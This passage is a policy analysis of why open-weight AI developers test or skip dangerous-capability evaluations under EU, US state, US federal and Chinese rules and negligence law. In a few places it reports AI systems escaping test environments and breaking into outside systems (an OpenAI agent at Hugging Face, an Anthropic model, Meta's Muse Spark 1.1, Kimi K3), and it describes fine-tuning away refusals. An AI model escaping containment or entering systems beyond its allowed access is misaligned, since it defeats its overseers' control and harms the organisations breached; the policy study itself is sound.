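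Public rankings could make careful testing more visible. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) gives models letter grades on the main risks in the EU's code of practice for AI developers. Others can repeat its tests, so a company with a poor grade can't easily dismiss it as one tester's opinion. But several of the tests measure how a model responds to harmful requests. In the hacking test, for example, the best outcome is a refusal and the worst is a complete answer with working code. An open-weight developer could improve that grade just by training the model to refuse more often, so this kind of ranking rewards work on safeguards more than finding out what the model can do without them. Developers would have more reason to run adversarial fine-tuning tests if rankings gave credit for them.

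Some developers instead pay outsiders to test their models and then publish the results. The company behind Beam did this in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which includes hacking tests by the security firm Irregular. Such results can carry more weight than the developer's own, though the developer still chooses whom to hire. Irregular has also tested a model on its own initiative, running GLM-5.2 on hardware it controlled. *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that the model solved three technical tasks requiring several steps of exploitation and made real progress on challenges it did not finish.

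Companies have also promised to test their models. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, developers including Meta, Mistral and Zhipu AI (now Z.AI) agreed to assess severe risks before deploying their most advanced models and to publish safety frameworks by February 2025. In December 2024, DeepSeek and 16 other Chinese companies signed separate commitments, which included red-teaming their models. Neither set of commitments was legally binding.

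Developers' safety promises have had mixed results. Many developers wrote safety frameworks, including the twelve whose policies Zhang compared, and outsiders can hold a company to a written framework. But Z.AI released GLM-5.2 sixteen months after the Seoul deadline without publishing a framework for it, and DeepSeek released V3.2 a year after its own promise without any apparent safety tests. Neither company seems to have lost customers as a result. A promise gives a developer a reason to test if breaking it has consequences, and so far the consequences look small.

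### A reputation that open developers share

A disaster involving one open-weight model could damage every company that publishes weights. In August, the United States was reported to be considering a ban on open-weight AI (Udinmwen, 2026, *Chinese GLM-5.2 steals the spotlight after Hugging Face breach*). A month earlier, policy analysts had warned that China might soon change its own approach (Shen, 2026, *China’s AI rise is powered by open-weight models*). For a company whose strategy depends on publishing weights, a ban would be far worse than bad press. This may be the most powerful reputational reason to test, and it grew stronger during 2026 as the models became better at hacking.

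Each developer controls only a small part of the risk of a ban. Suppose ten developers each have a 5% chance of releasing a dangerous model, and one such release would be enough to cause a ban. If nobody tests, the chance of a ban is about 40%. If one developer runs a perfect test and withholds any dangerous model, the chance falls only to about 37%, and that developer still pays the full cost of its testing. If all ten did the same, the chance would fall to zero. Open developers therefore have a stronger reason to want their rivals to test than to go first themselves.

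## Testing duties under the EU AI Act

If each open-weight developer would prefer to leave testing to its rivals, a law requiring all of them to test could benefit them all. The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, comes closest to such a law. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate those models, even if they publish the weights. Its effect on incentives depends on which models it covers, how much testing it requires, and how likely the European Commission is to punish developers that don't comply.

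### Which models the duty covers

The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays significant generality and can competently perform a wide range of tasks. The European Commission's *General FAQ* gives the rule of thumb that a model qualifies if it took more than 10^23 operations to train and can generate language or turn text into images or video. Training a model with a billion parameters takes roughly that much computation, so nearly every well-known open-weight language model qualifies. The duties fall on the "provider", the company that first makes the model available in the EU under its own name. Offering it for download counts, even if the company has no office in Europe.

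The testing duty applies only to general-purpose models with systemic risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a model falls into this group if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts. An annex to the Act lists the criteria, which include the model's size, its benchmark results and its number of registered users. The last criterion works poorly for open-weight models, because people who download a model don't register with its developer.

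The Act's preamble, reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu, describes training computation as one of several approximations of capability. Engineers usually estimate it by multiplying six operations by the number of parameters used per token and the number of training tokens. A model that uses 70 billion parameters for every token would cross the threshold of 10^25 operations after about 24 trillion tokens. Many open-weight models need less computation because they use only a small share of their parameters for each token. DeepSeek-V3, the base for R1, used about 37 billion per token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, for a total of 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the threshold.

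OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b was probably below the threshold too. Its training took 2.1 million processor-hours on chips that perform about 10^15 operations a second at the precision usual for training, so it used at most about 7.6 × 10^24 operations. The official count can also include computing used to produce synthetic training data, which might put the model over the threshold. If the estimate is right, the Act did not require OpenAI's test of the model, which is the most thorough published for any open-weight model. The largest Llama 3 model, at 3.8 × 10^25 operations, was well over the threshold. Kimi K3 may be as well, since it has 2.8 trillion parameters.

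A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will, according to Hannes Snellman's *Art. 52 AI Act*. In the same notification, the developer can argue that its model doesn't belong in the group. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains that this argument must be based on what the model can do.

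The Commission reads "high-impact" as matching or exceeding the most advanced models, so an open-weight developer several months behind the frontier could argue that its model does neither. It would need to test the model for evidence, but it would have a reason not to test very hard, since a low score helps its case. The developer also takes a risk, because if the Commission rejects the argument, the duties apply from the moment the model crossed the threshold.

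### The open-source exemption

The European Commission's *Article 53* page sets out the duties of every provider of a general-purpose model and which of those duties don't apply to open-source releases. To qualify for the exemption, the developer must use a licence that lets anyone access, use, modify and distribute the model, and must publish the weights along with information on the model's architecture and use. The Commission adds that the developer can't charge for the model. Article 54, which requires developers outside the EU to appoint a representative there, has a similar exemption. Neither exemption applies to models with systemic risk.

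| Duty | Closed, no systemic risk | Open-source, no systemic risk | Systemic risk, open or closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record the testing process and results, for the AI Office on request | Yes | No | Yes |
| Tell companies building on the model about its capabilities and limitations | Yes | No | Yes |
| Appoint an EU representative, if based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| Adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
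| Evaluate the model, mitigate risks, report incidents, secure the model | No | No | Yes |

Below the systemic-risk level, releasing a model openly removes one legal reason to keep a record of tests. The effect is small because the Act doesn't require anyone to test for dangerous capabilities at that level. A closed developer that ran no such tests could comply by recording the ordinary tests it did run.

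The Commission justifies the exemption on the grounds that open-source models support research and innovation and are transparent by nature. That is a fair reason to waive paperwork about a model's design, much of which anyone can read from the published files, but not to waive dangerous-capability tests, because nobody can tell from a model's weights alone whether it would help someone make a pathogen. It therefore makes sense that the exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. This limit also distinguishes the European approach from the American voluntary review, which, according to MacCarthy, apparently leaves out open-weight models.

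### What Article 55 requires

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* lists four duties for a provider of a model with systemic risk. It must evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, which include adversarial testing, and document the work. It must assess and mitigate systemic risks that could arise from developing, releasing or using the model. It must report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. And it must protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack. The dangers in question, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), include weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation.

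The Act requires developers to run tests, run them well and act on the results. It doesn't require them to publish the results, and the AI Office must keep what it receives confidential. This largely avoids the problem of strategic ignorance, because developers must test but can report in private. But outsiders can't tell whether a developer has complied, since it doesn't have to publish anything.

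Two of the four duties are poorly suited to open-weight models. A developer that can't see how people use its model will hear of few incidents to report, and securing the weights against theft is pointless once anyone can download them. The evaluation duty doesn't have these problems, but its timing matters more than for closed models, because a test after release could not prevent anything. Article 55 doesn't specify when the developer must test, but Recital 114, in the preamble, calls for testing in particular before the model's first release.

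The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the €15 million limit applies to providers with turnover below €500 million. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) puts the maximum for Alphabet at more than €9 billion. Z.AI had revenue of $105 million in 2025, and 3% of that is only about $3 million, so its maximum is €15 million, well over a tenth of its revenue. Smaller open-weight developers face a larger maximum fine relative to their size than the largest companies do.

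Even a small chance of a fine that size can make cheap tests worthwhile for developers, but they must see enforcement as more likely before they run expensive ones. In the worked example, an open developer that bears 0.5% of the harm and must withhold a dangerous model loses 2.5 units by running a free test. If each unit is worth $100,000 and we count a euro as a dollar for simplicity, €15 million is 150 units. The developer would then test if it saw more than a 1.7% chance of the maximum fine for not testing. If the test cost 19 units, as much as the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, the chance would have to exceed about 14%.

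### What the Code of Practice adds

"State of the art" is a vague standard. The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, makes it more specific. Signing is voluntary. A developer that signs can use the Code to show that it complies with the Act, and one that doesn't must convince the Commission that its own methods are adequate.

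Under the Code's safety and security chapter, signatories are expected to examine every model with systemic risk for four dangers: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm. Evaluators must draw out a model's abilities as well as a realistic attacker could. Safeguards must withstand attacks such as hostile fine-tuning, given how the developer releases the model. For an open release, these two requirements together amount to something like OpenAI's adversarial fine-tuning test. But the chapter doesn't specify how much fine-tuning is enough, so a signatory could argue for only removing the model's refusals, as Thinking Machines did, without teaching it anything new.

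The chapter suggests staged access as one safeguard, including withholding the weights at first. It also requires developers to use independent evaluators as well as their own staff. A developer can go without them if it searched early and found nobody qualified, which could happen because evaluators are scarce.

After release, signatories must keep watching for signs that the risk has become unacceptable. Many of the suggested methods work for open weights, including bug bounties, reporting channels, and searches of software repositories, known malware and public forums. Signatories must also give enough independent researchers free access to the most capable version of the model and to the version with the fewest safeguards. Publishing the weights is one accepted way to provide this access, so open release meets part of the requirement. The security measures no longer apply once the weights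 are public, which also saves the developer money. The developer must still do the same testing before release.

The largest exception is for models that are "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must have passed the full assessment or, in some cases, have been on the market before the chapter appeared. The new model must score at most negligibly higher on relevant benchmarks and have no known feature likely to raise the risk. The signatory then does not have to use outside evaluators, give researchers access or publish a summary of its findings.

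This saves work on minor updates. It also does more to stop small increases in capability from adding up than a comparison with rivals' latest releases, because the new model can't be noticeably more capable than its reference. But it relies on quick benchmarks. If a developer keeps one model's weights closed and later publishes those of a near-identical model, the danger may change even though the scores don't. The developer would have to recognise that the change in release matters.

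### Who has signed

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI have signed the EU's general-purpose AI code of practice, and Christoph calls Meta the most prominent company that hasn't. The Commission's first list of signatories, from August 2025, also included IBM and Microsoft. At that point xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter, and the list included no Chinese developer. The Commission says in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* that most of the relevant providers have signed.

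Open weights are a sideline for Google and OpenAI. Mistral is the notable signatory among companies known mainly for open weights. Signing commits it to far more than the moderation framework that Özcan and colleagues found in 2025. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI, which publish most of the strongest open-weight models, were not on the first list of signatories. According to Huxiu's *欧盟的“有条件需要* (2026), Chinese model developers also stayed out of a separate EU code on labelling AI-generated content, which Meta did sign. A company that stays out still has the same legal duties. Christoph notes that it can expect more requests for information than signatories receive, and must answer in more detail.

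### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but for the first year the Commission had no power to enforce them. It promised signatories that it would treat gaps in their compliance as good-faith failures. The law firm WSGR notes that models already on the market when the duties took effect have until 2 August 2027 to comply. DeepSeek R1, Qwen3, Gemma 3 and GLM-4.5 all came out before the duties took effect, so the lack of tampering tests that Casper and colleagues recorded for them is almost no evidence of whether the Act works.

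Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, access and evaluate models, require safeguards, have models withdrawn, and impose fines. It prefers to begin with what it calls technical compliance dialogues. The AI Office has also opened a channel for whistleblowers at AI companies. This may help against strategic ignorance, because employees usually know about a decision not to run a test even if nobody recorded it.

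The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. The most direct account of them is *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers in the EU. The letters were titled "Simple request for information", and providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55.

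Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, described the safety questions to Euractiv that week (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). The questions covered how companies protect models from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor use after release. A separate set of questions about copyright went to more than 30 companies.

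The safety questions, as Virkkunen describes them, suit closed models better than open-weight ones. An open-weight developer could answer the question about theft by saying that it gives the model away, and the question about monitoring by saying that it mostly can't monitor. Virkkunen doesn't mention a question about whether a developer has retrained its own model to see how dangerous it could become, though the letters may include one.

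The Commission has not said whether any open-weight developer received an information request. Virkkunen wrote on LinkedIn that the companies are located across the world (The Star, *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers*, 2026), and a spokesman placed them in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, 2026). Meta and Mistral had not replied when Euractiv asked whether the Commission had contacted them. Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026) names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as recipients but says the full list is secret.

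The clearest confirmation came in October, when Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI has published weights, but the questions were about an OpenAI agent that escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model that entered three outside organisations' systems. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) adds that the two companies had volunteered documents, which the AI Office found insufficient. Some Chinese developers probably got at least the copyright questions, given the mention of Asia. There is no public evidence that the Commission has questioned anyone about testing an open-weight model.

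Virkkunen said the Commission didn't send the safety questions to every provider because it had already been in close contact with some. The lack of a request therefore doesn't prove neglect. But the known follow-up has gone only to the same two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked them how many incidents there had been and how they had changed their safety practices.

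Staffing may explain part of this. In June, 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The research group Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 people by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone. The summer's most alarming incidents came from closed American models, so a small office would reasonably start with those. Open-weight developers therefore seem less likely to be fined for now, and in the worked example the likelihood of a fine determines whether an expensive test is worth running.

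Uuk also describes an open letter in which Pour Demain, two other organisations and several researchers urge EU leaders to follow the requests with evaluations, fines and, if necessary, removal from the market. The signatories complain that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations, and ask the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing and test results. Open weights make test results easier to check, because the AI Office can download the model and test it without asking the developer, as some EU agencies already do. A false claim about the model's abilities would therefore be risky. The computing used in training is harder to verify from outside.

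### Developers outside Europe

The Act applies to foreign developers, but a company that gives its model away may have no European office, staff or bank account, which would make a fine difficult to collect. An order to withdraw the model would stop some downloads but would not recall copies already downloaded, and the company might lose little by ignoring the order.

A developer can also try to exclude the EU. Meta's licence for Llama 4 withheld rights from people and companies based there, though that does little to keep the files out. Under the Commission's guidelines, if a developer has clearly ruled out use in the EU and another company builds the model into a product for sale there, that company counts as the model's provider and becomes responsible for the testing. The weights are already public by then, so its tests can protect its own customers but can't affect the release.

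Supporters of the Act rely more on access to Europe's market than on its courts to get developers to comply. The EU has about 450 million consumers, and Huxiu argues that developers must comply to sell to them. Siemens is building Alibaba's Qwen models into its industrial software. A company with such customers could lose European revenue if it doesn't comply, and a large buyer may demand proof of compliance to protect itself. Alibaba therefore has a good reason to meet the Act's requirements, but a developer that publishes weights for prestige or to attract programmers, and earns its money at home, has much less reason to do so.

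### Staying below the threshold

A developer that trains a model with 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the threshold, avoids the testing duty, and if it publishes under an open-source licence it avoids most of the paperwork too. This incentive is probably too small to make a leading company accept a weaker model. The greater problem is that developers are learning to do more with less computing, partly because Chinese companies have trouble buying advanced chips. As a result, models can become dangerous without crossing the threshold, even if no developer is trying to stay below it.

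Under Article 51, the Commission must adjust the threshold when technology makes that necessary, and it can designate a model regardless of how much computing power was used to train it. These powers work reasonably well for closed models, because a company can still test a hosted model and add safeguards after the Commission designates it. With open weights, the Commission would usually learn what a model can do only after release. Designation would then come too late for that model, though it would put the developer on notice about its next one. The Commission could designate a model before release only if the AI Office knew it was coming, and a developer below the threshold has no duty to notify the office.

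### Models that are not yet on the market

The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, and IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* finds the same exclusion in the rules on the Act's scope. Huxiu's commentary argues that this exclusion may have exempted the OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face from the testing duties, because OpenAI used it only for research and never planned to release it. Euronews found that lawyers disagreed about whether the Act covers such a model.

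The gap is narrower under the Commission's guidelines, where a company's internal use of a model can count as placing it on the market if that use is essential to a service the company sells or affects people's rights. Article 55 also mentions risks that arise from development, and the duty to notify begins once a developer knows its model will cross the threshold. The guidelines are not binding, however, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

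Publishing weights plainly places a model on the market, so in that respect the gap hardly matters for open-weight developers. It still matters because the Commission's powers to demand evaluations and order safeguards are weakest before release, when testing an open-weight model is most useful. The Act therefore relies almost entirely on the threat of a later fine to get developers to test before release.

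### People who modify a model

Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. For a model exactly at the systemic-risk threshold, a third is 3.3 × 10^24 operations. OpenAI's hypothetical attacker could perform at most about 1.8 × 10^24 operations with $1 million at two dollars a processor-hour. Removing a model's refusals for a few tens of dollars would use less than a ten-thousandth of the limit. Practically none of the dangerous modifications that researchers have demonstrated would therefore give the modifier any duty to test.

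The Commission set the limit high so that the many companies adapting models for ordinary purposes would not face rules meant for large developers. Even a modifier above the limit only has to document its own changes. A lower limit would mainly affect honest developers, since criminals would not submit evaluations to the AI Office. One example is a company that trains an open model on specialist biology data and publishes the result without considering who else might use it. A testing duty based on the subject of the new data would cover that company without burdening everyone else, but the guidelines base the limit only on the amount of computing used.

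Because these duties don't cover those who modify a model, the Act relies more on the original developer, which must assess the risks from the model's use and is the only party with a legal reason to examine what others could turn the model into. This makes the adversarial fine-tuning test more important under European law than the wording of Article 55 suggests.

### Releases before and after 2 August 2026

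Comparing open-weight releases from before and after enforcement began gives a first look at the Act's effect. Before enforcement, Z.AI released GLM-5.2 without results from hacking tests, and Kimi K3's model card had none either. Afterwards, both companies reported hacking tests with their next models, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro.

Enforcement could explain the timing, but so could other events. The break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models happened that same summer, and the open-weight models themselves were becoming much better at hacking. What the companies published also suggests a cause other than the Act. A developer preparing for the AI Office would also need results on biological weapons, manipulation and loss of control, whereas Z.AI and Moonshot wrote mainly about hacking, which was in the news and which their business customers ask about. DeepSeek's December policy is a closer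 match because it covers the same four dangers as the Code, though it took much of its approach from a Chinese framework. Z.AI and Moonshot may have sent fuller results to the AI Office in confidence, in which case the Act could be working without outsiders being able to tell.

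## State, federal and Chinese rules, and liability for harm

The EU's AI Office treats what developers tell it as confidential. Three American states instead require the largest developers to publish summaries of their test results, but let them choose the tests. The federal government reviews some models before release under a voluntary programme that reportedly excludes open-weight models, and China's binding rules mainly govern what chatbots may say. Where no regulator asks for a test, the prospect of a lawsuit may matter more, because liability law largely determines how much of the harm a developer must pay for.

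### Three state laws

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 share most of its wording. All three cover "frontier models", defined as general models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Most duties apply to "large frontier developers", which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

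Under SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a large developer must publish a safety framework describing how it judges whether a model could cause a catastrophe, what it does about the risk and how it uses outside assessors. When it releases a frontier model, it must also publish a summary of its assessments under the framework and their results. A catastrophe is a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, and in which the model gave expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or other serious crime without human oversight, or escaped control.

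The table below also draws on the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Results of risk assessments | Summary at release | Summary at release | Summary at release, in machine-readable form |
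| Independent audit | No | No | Every year |
| Time to report a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

None of these laws requires a developer to run a specific test. The company writes its own framework, and the state can fine the company for violating it, so a cautious lawyer might advise promising little. Illinois also requires an audit, which Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes as the first that any state has required. The auditor checks whether the company followed its framework and the law's other rules, but doesn't have to test the model. All three laws ban materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a company that tested very little would risk violating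 that ban if it told the public that its model was safe.

The penalties are also small compared with the cost of good tests. In the worked example, the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues would cost $1.9 million (19 units), while a $1 million fine is 10 units. Even if a fine of that size were certain, it wouldn't make such a trial worth running, although a company could commit several violations, and the publicity might hurt it more than the fine. The laws therefore do more to get existing results published than to get new tests run. Like other disclosure rules, they could even discourage tests beyond those the framework promises.

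### Which open-weight developers the state laws cover

The state laws have no exemption for open weights. They define deploying a model to include making it available for others to copy or modify, which plainly covers releasing weights. They also limit arguments based on marginal risk. A developer may disregard information that the public can already get in a similar form, but only if a source other than a foundation model provides it. It therefore can't leave a danger out of its assessment just because a rival's downloadable model offers the same help.

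The threshold of 10^26 operations probably excludes nearly every open-weight model released so far. The largest Llama 3 model used 38% of that amount in training, gpt-oss-120b less than 8%, and DeepSeek-V3 about 3%. Kimi K3 is harder to judge because its training compute depends on how many of its 2.8 trillion parameters it uses for each token. If it used 100 billion, Moonshot would have needed about 167 trillion training tokens to reach the threshold, 11 times as many as DeepSeek-V3 had.

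The revenue test excludes other developers. Z.AI earned $105 million in 2025, so even if it trained a model above the computing threshold, it would only have to publish basic facts, such as the model's languages and intended uses, and report serious incidents. The penalties for missing documents and reports apply only to large developers, so it is unclear what would happen if Z.AI didn't comply. Meta, Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Alibaba meet the revenue test. Meta is perhaps the most likely to be covered soon because, according to MacCarthy, it plans to release the weights of its Muse Spark 1.2 model. If Meta used more than 10^26 operations to train the model, California will require a summary of its risk assessments by the day of release.

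The laws don't shift these duties to anyone else. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that companies that only host or build on other people's models are not frontier developers under the RAISE Act. Someone who spends tens of dollars removing a model's refusals isn't one either, because the definition depends on the computing power that person used.

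The version of the RAISE Act that New York's governor signed in December 2025 also covered some models distilled from frontier models, meaning smaller models that a developer trained using a larger model or its output. A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* gives the cut-off as $5 million in computing costs. This clause might have covered some cheaper open-weight models from well-funded developers, but the amended law omits it.

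The governor's approval message addressed the loss of monitoring. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) quotes the message as allowing a developer to describe the limits of its knowledge when it reports an incident involving a model modified by an unaffiliated party. This is reasonable, since the developer may know only what it reads in the news, but open developers will learn less from incident reports about what to test next.

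Congress could replace these state laws with a federal one. Pozza, Scott and White note that the New York law is in tension with the Trump administration's efforts to get a single federal law. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it.

### The federal review

The federal review is voluntary and largely secret. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed the order that set up the review, according to Mondaq. Under the order, the government asks companies to submit advanced models for review 30 days before release. An earlier draft would have made testing mandatory and allowed 90 days for it, according to The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order*.

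Officials showed companies the detailed framework on 4 August. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), which relies on unnamed sources, says the framework covers closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either. The exact threshold is classified, and the government shares it with developers only "as appropriate", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). During the 30 days, the company must limit its own employees' access to the model, store it in a high-security environment and log who uses it. The framework excludes open models and states that nothing in it restricts them after release.

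The exclusion may not have lasted. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reported that officials had told companies at the same meeting that they were considering extending the framework to open-weight models. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), citing American press reports, added that an open-weight model could face review later if it made a breakthrough in capability. PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) reported that by 13 August the White House was preparing to include powerful open-weight models. But the framework was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, so outsiders couldn't check whether the rule had changed.

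This secrecy is a problem for open-weight developers. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the White House largely left open-source developers out of the August preview. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) found that companies working with open weights were unsure whether they could submit a model. A small developer that wanted government experts to test its model for hacking ability before an irreversible release might therefore not know whom to ask.

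### The case for reviewing open weights

In August 2026 MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, argued in Tech Policy Press that the review should cover open-weight models. His best example is Meta, whose closed model Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet during a hacking test because of a mistake by the testing company, and altered another company's internal systems. He sees no reason to exempt Muse Spark 1.2 from the same scrutiny merely because Meta plans to publish its weights. The ordinary risks of using a model don't depend on that business decision, and open models can misbehave too. Security researchers reported that Kimi K3 had also escaped its test environment, although it didn't break into anyone else's systems.

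He then answers two objections. One is that review is pointless because downloaders can remove a model's safeguards. He replies that people can also remove safeguards from closed models, for instance by fine-tuning them. That is true but not very convincing, since the host of a closed model can respond. A stronger reply would be that capability tests remain useful however easily people can remove safeguards.

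The other objection is that a government can't ban weights that are already on thousands of computers. MacCarthy answers that most people get them through platforms such as Hugging Face or run them on servers from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which American law can reach. Dangerous models would still circulate illegally after a ban, but ordinary companies wouldn't use them. A ban would work better against casual misuse than against a foreign intelligence service, and MacCarthy accepts that reaching offshore users would take cooperation with China. The difficulty of removing copies is also an argument for reviewing models before release, when none are in circulation.

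He considers the programme voluntary in name only, because the government can threaten uncooperative companies with export controls or other measures. He also argues that China would have more reason to cooperate on AI safety if access to the American market depended on compliance. That might influence Alibaba, but a developer that earns nothing in America could ignore the condition and publish its weights anyway.

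### What happens if only closed developers face review

Requiring government review only for closed models gives companies a reason to publish weights. In the worked example, a developer bears 0.5% of the harm and would earn 100 from a closed release or 95 from an open one. Without a review requirement, it keeps the model closed because it expects to net 99.75 from a closed release and 92.5 from an open one. If a 30-day review reduces its earnings by 10, the closed release is worth only 89.75, so the developer publishes the weights without any government review. The expected harm rises from 50 to 500.

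Few leading companies are so close to indifferent, since most would lose far more than a twentieth of their earnings by publishing their best models. A company like Meta, which makes some versions open and keeps others closed, is the more realistic case, but even there the review would be one consideration among many.

The exemption is more likely to affect competition. A closed developer that waits 30 days loses a month of a lead that AISI put at 4 to 7 months for cyber tasks. Fortune notes that the exemption could help companies trying to catch up, and that it leaves the Chinese open-weight models that worry Washington most outside the framework. Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, similarly complains in TechCentral.ie that a voluntary framework for closed models alone "concentrates the uncertainty" on a handful of companies.

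The effect on developers' own testing is less certain. A company that expects government experts to examine its model has a reason to find any problems first, and the exemption removes that reason for open developers. But this weakens the incentive only somewhat, because CAISI tests prominent open-weight models anyway, though exempt developers aren't expected to wait for the results. The review also seems to concentrate on hacking, so extending it to open weights might add few tests for biological weapons.

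### Chinese rules

China's main binding rules on generative AI, the Interim Measures of 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. A company whose service could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. The Measures exempt organisations that develop a model without offering it to the Chinese public, so a company that only published weights might not need to register. DeepSeek and Moonshot also run chat services, so the exemption doesn't cover everything they do.

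The assessment involves much testing, but little of it is for dangerous capabilities. A 2024 technical standard lists 31 risks, including threats to socialist values, discrimination and breaches of privacy. Under the standard, a service should refuse at least 95% of a sample of forbidden questions. Developers should also pay attention to the possible use of AI to write malware or make biological and chemical weapons, but the standard sets no test for either. Graham Webster, a researcher at Stanford, told The Next Web that Chinese rules target political content and social stability more than catastrophic misuse. A developer could spend heavily on passing the assessment and still learn almost nothing about what its model could do with the refusals removed.

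The draft export controls of October 2026 are more relevant because they deal with releasing technology abroad. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, they cover 23 AI technologies, including some models and agents. They exempt technology that is already public and offer simpler licensing for open-source exports. They don't cover foreigners' use of a model through a website or API. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* adds that, until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance.

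If the final rules keep this structure, publishing the weights of a restricted model for the first time would require a simple licence, while hosting the same model for foreign users would require none. Chinese officials would then have to approve some open releases in advance, when testing is most useful. The commerce ministry lists preventing misuse among its aims, so officials might ask for test results. But neither account mentions a requirement to supply them, and officials worried about losing valuable technology would look for different things from officials worried about pathogens.

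The Chinese documents that call for dangerous-capability tests are voluntary. Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory recommend in their framework that developers test for the same four dangers that DeepSeek's policy covers. The commitments that Chinese companies signed in December 2024 are less specific. The second version of the AI Safety Governance Framework, which a government-backed body issued in 2025, describes the risks of losing control of AI and of spreading knowledge about weapons, but it is only guidance. A Chinese developer that ran none of these tests would therefore break no clear domestic rule, though companies that depend on official goodwill may feel obliged to follow the guidance.

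### Negligence and what a developer should have known

The American state laws leave compensation to ordinary liability law. New York and Illinois rule out private lawsuits over violations of their acts, and in California only the attorney general can seek the penalty. But all three leave other legal duties in place, so the victim of an attack could still sue the developer for negligence. The victim would have to show that the developer owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and thereby caused the harm.

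American judges often weigh the cost of a precaution against the harm it would be expected to prevent, a comparison Judge Learned Hand set out in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). In the worked example, a perfect test costs the open developer 19, plus an average of 5 in lost earnings because the developer would withhold dangerous models. The total of 24 is far below the expected harm of 500, so skipping the test looks careless. If the developer had good reason to put the chance of danger at 0.1%, the expected harm would be only 10 and skipping the test would look reasonable. A developer well behind the frontier therefore has a defence, but it needs some evidence for the low estimate.

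This comparison covers harm to everyone, including people who never used the model. A developer that normally bears almost none of the harm could therefore bear most of it if a court finds it negligent. A developer that tested properly and acted on the results might owe nothing, even if the test missed the danger. That difference could give developers a strong incentive to test if they expect such cases to reach court.

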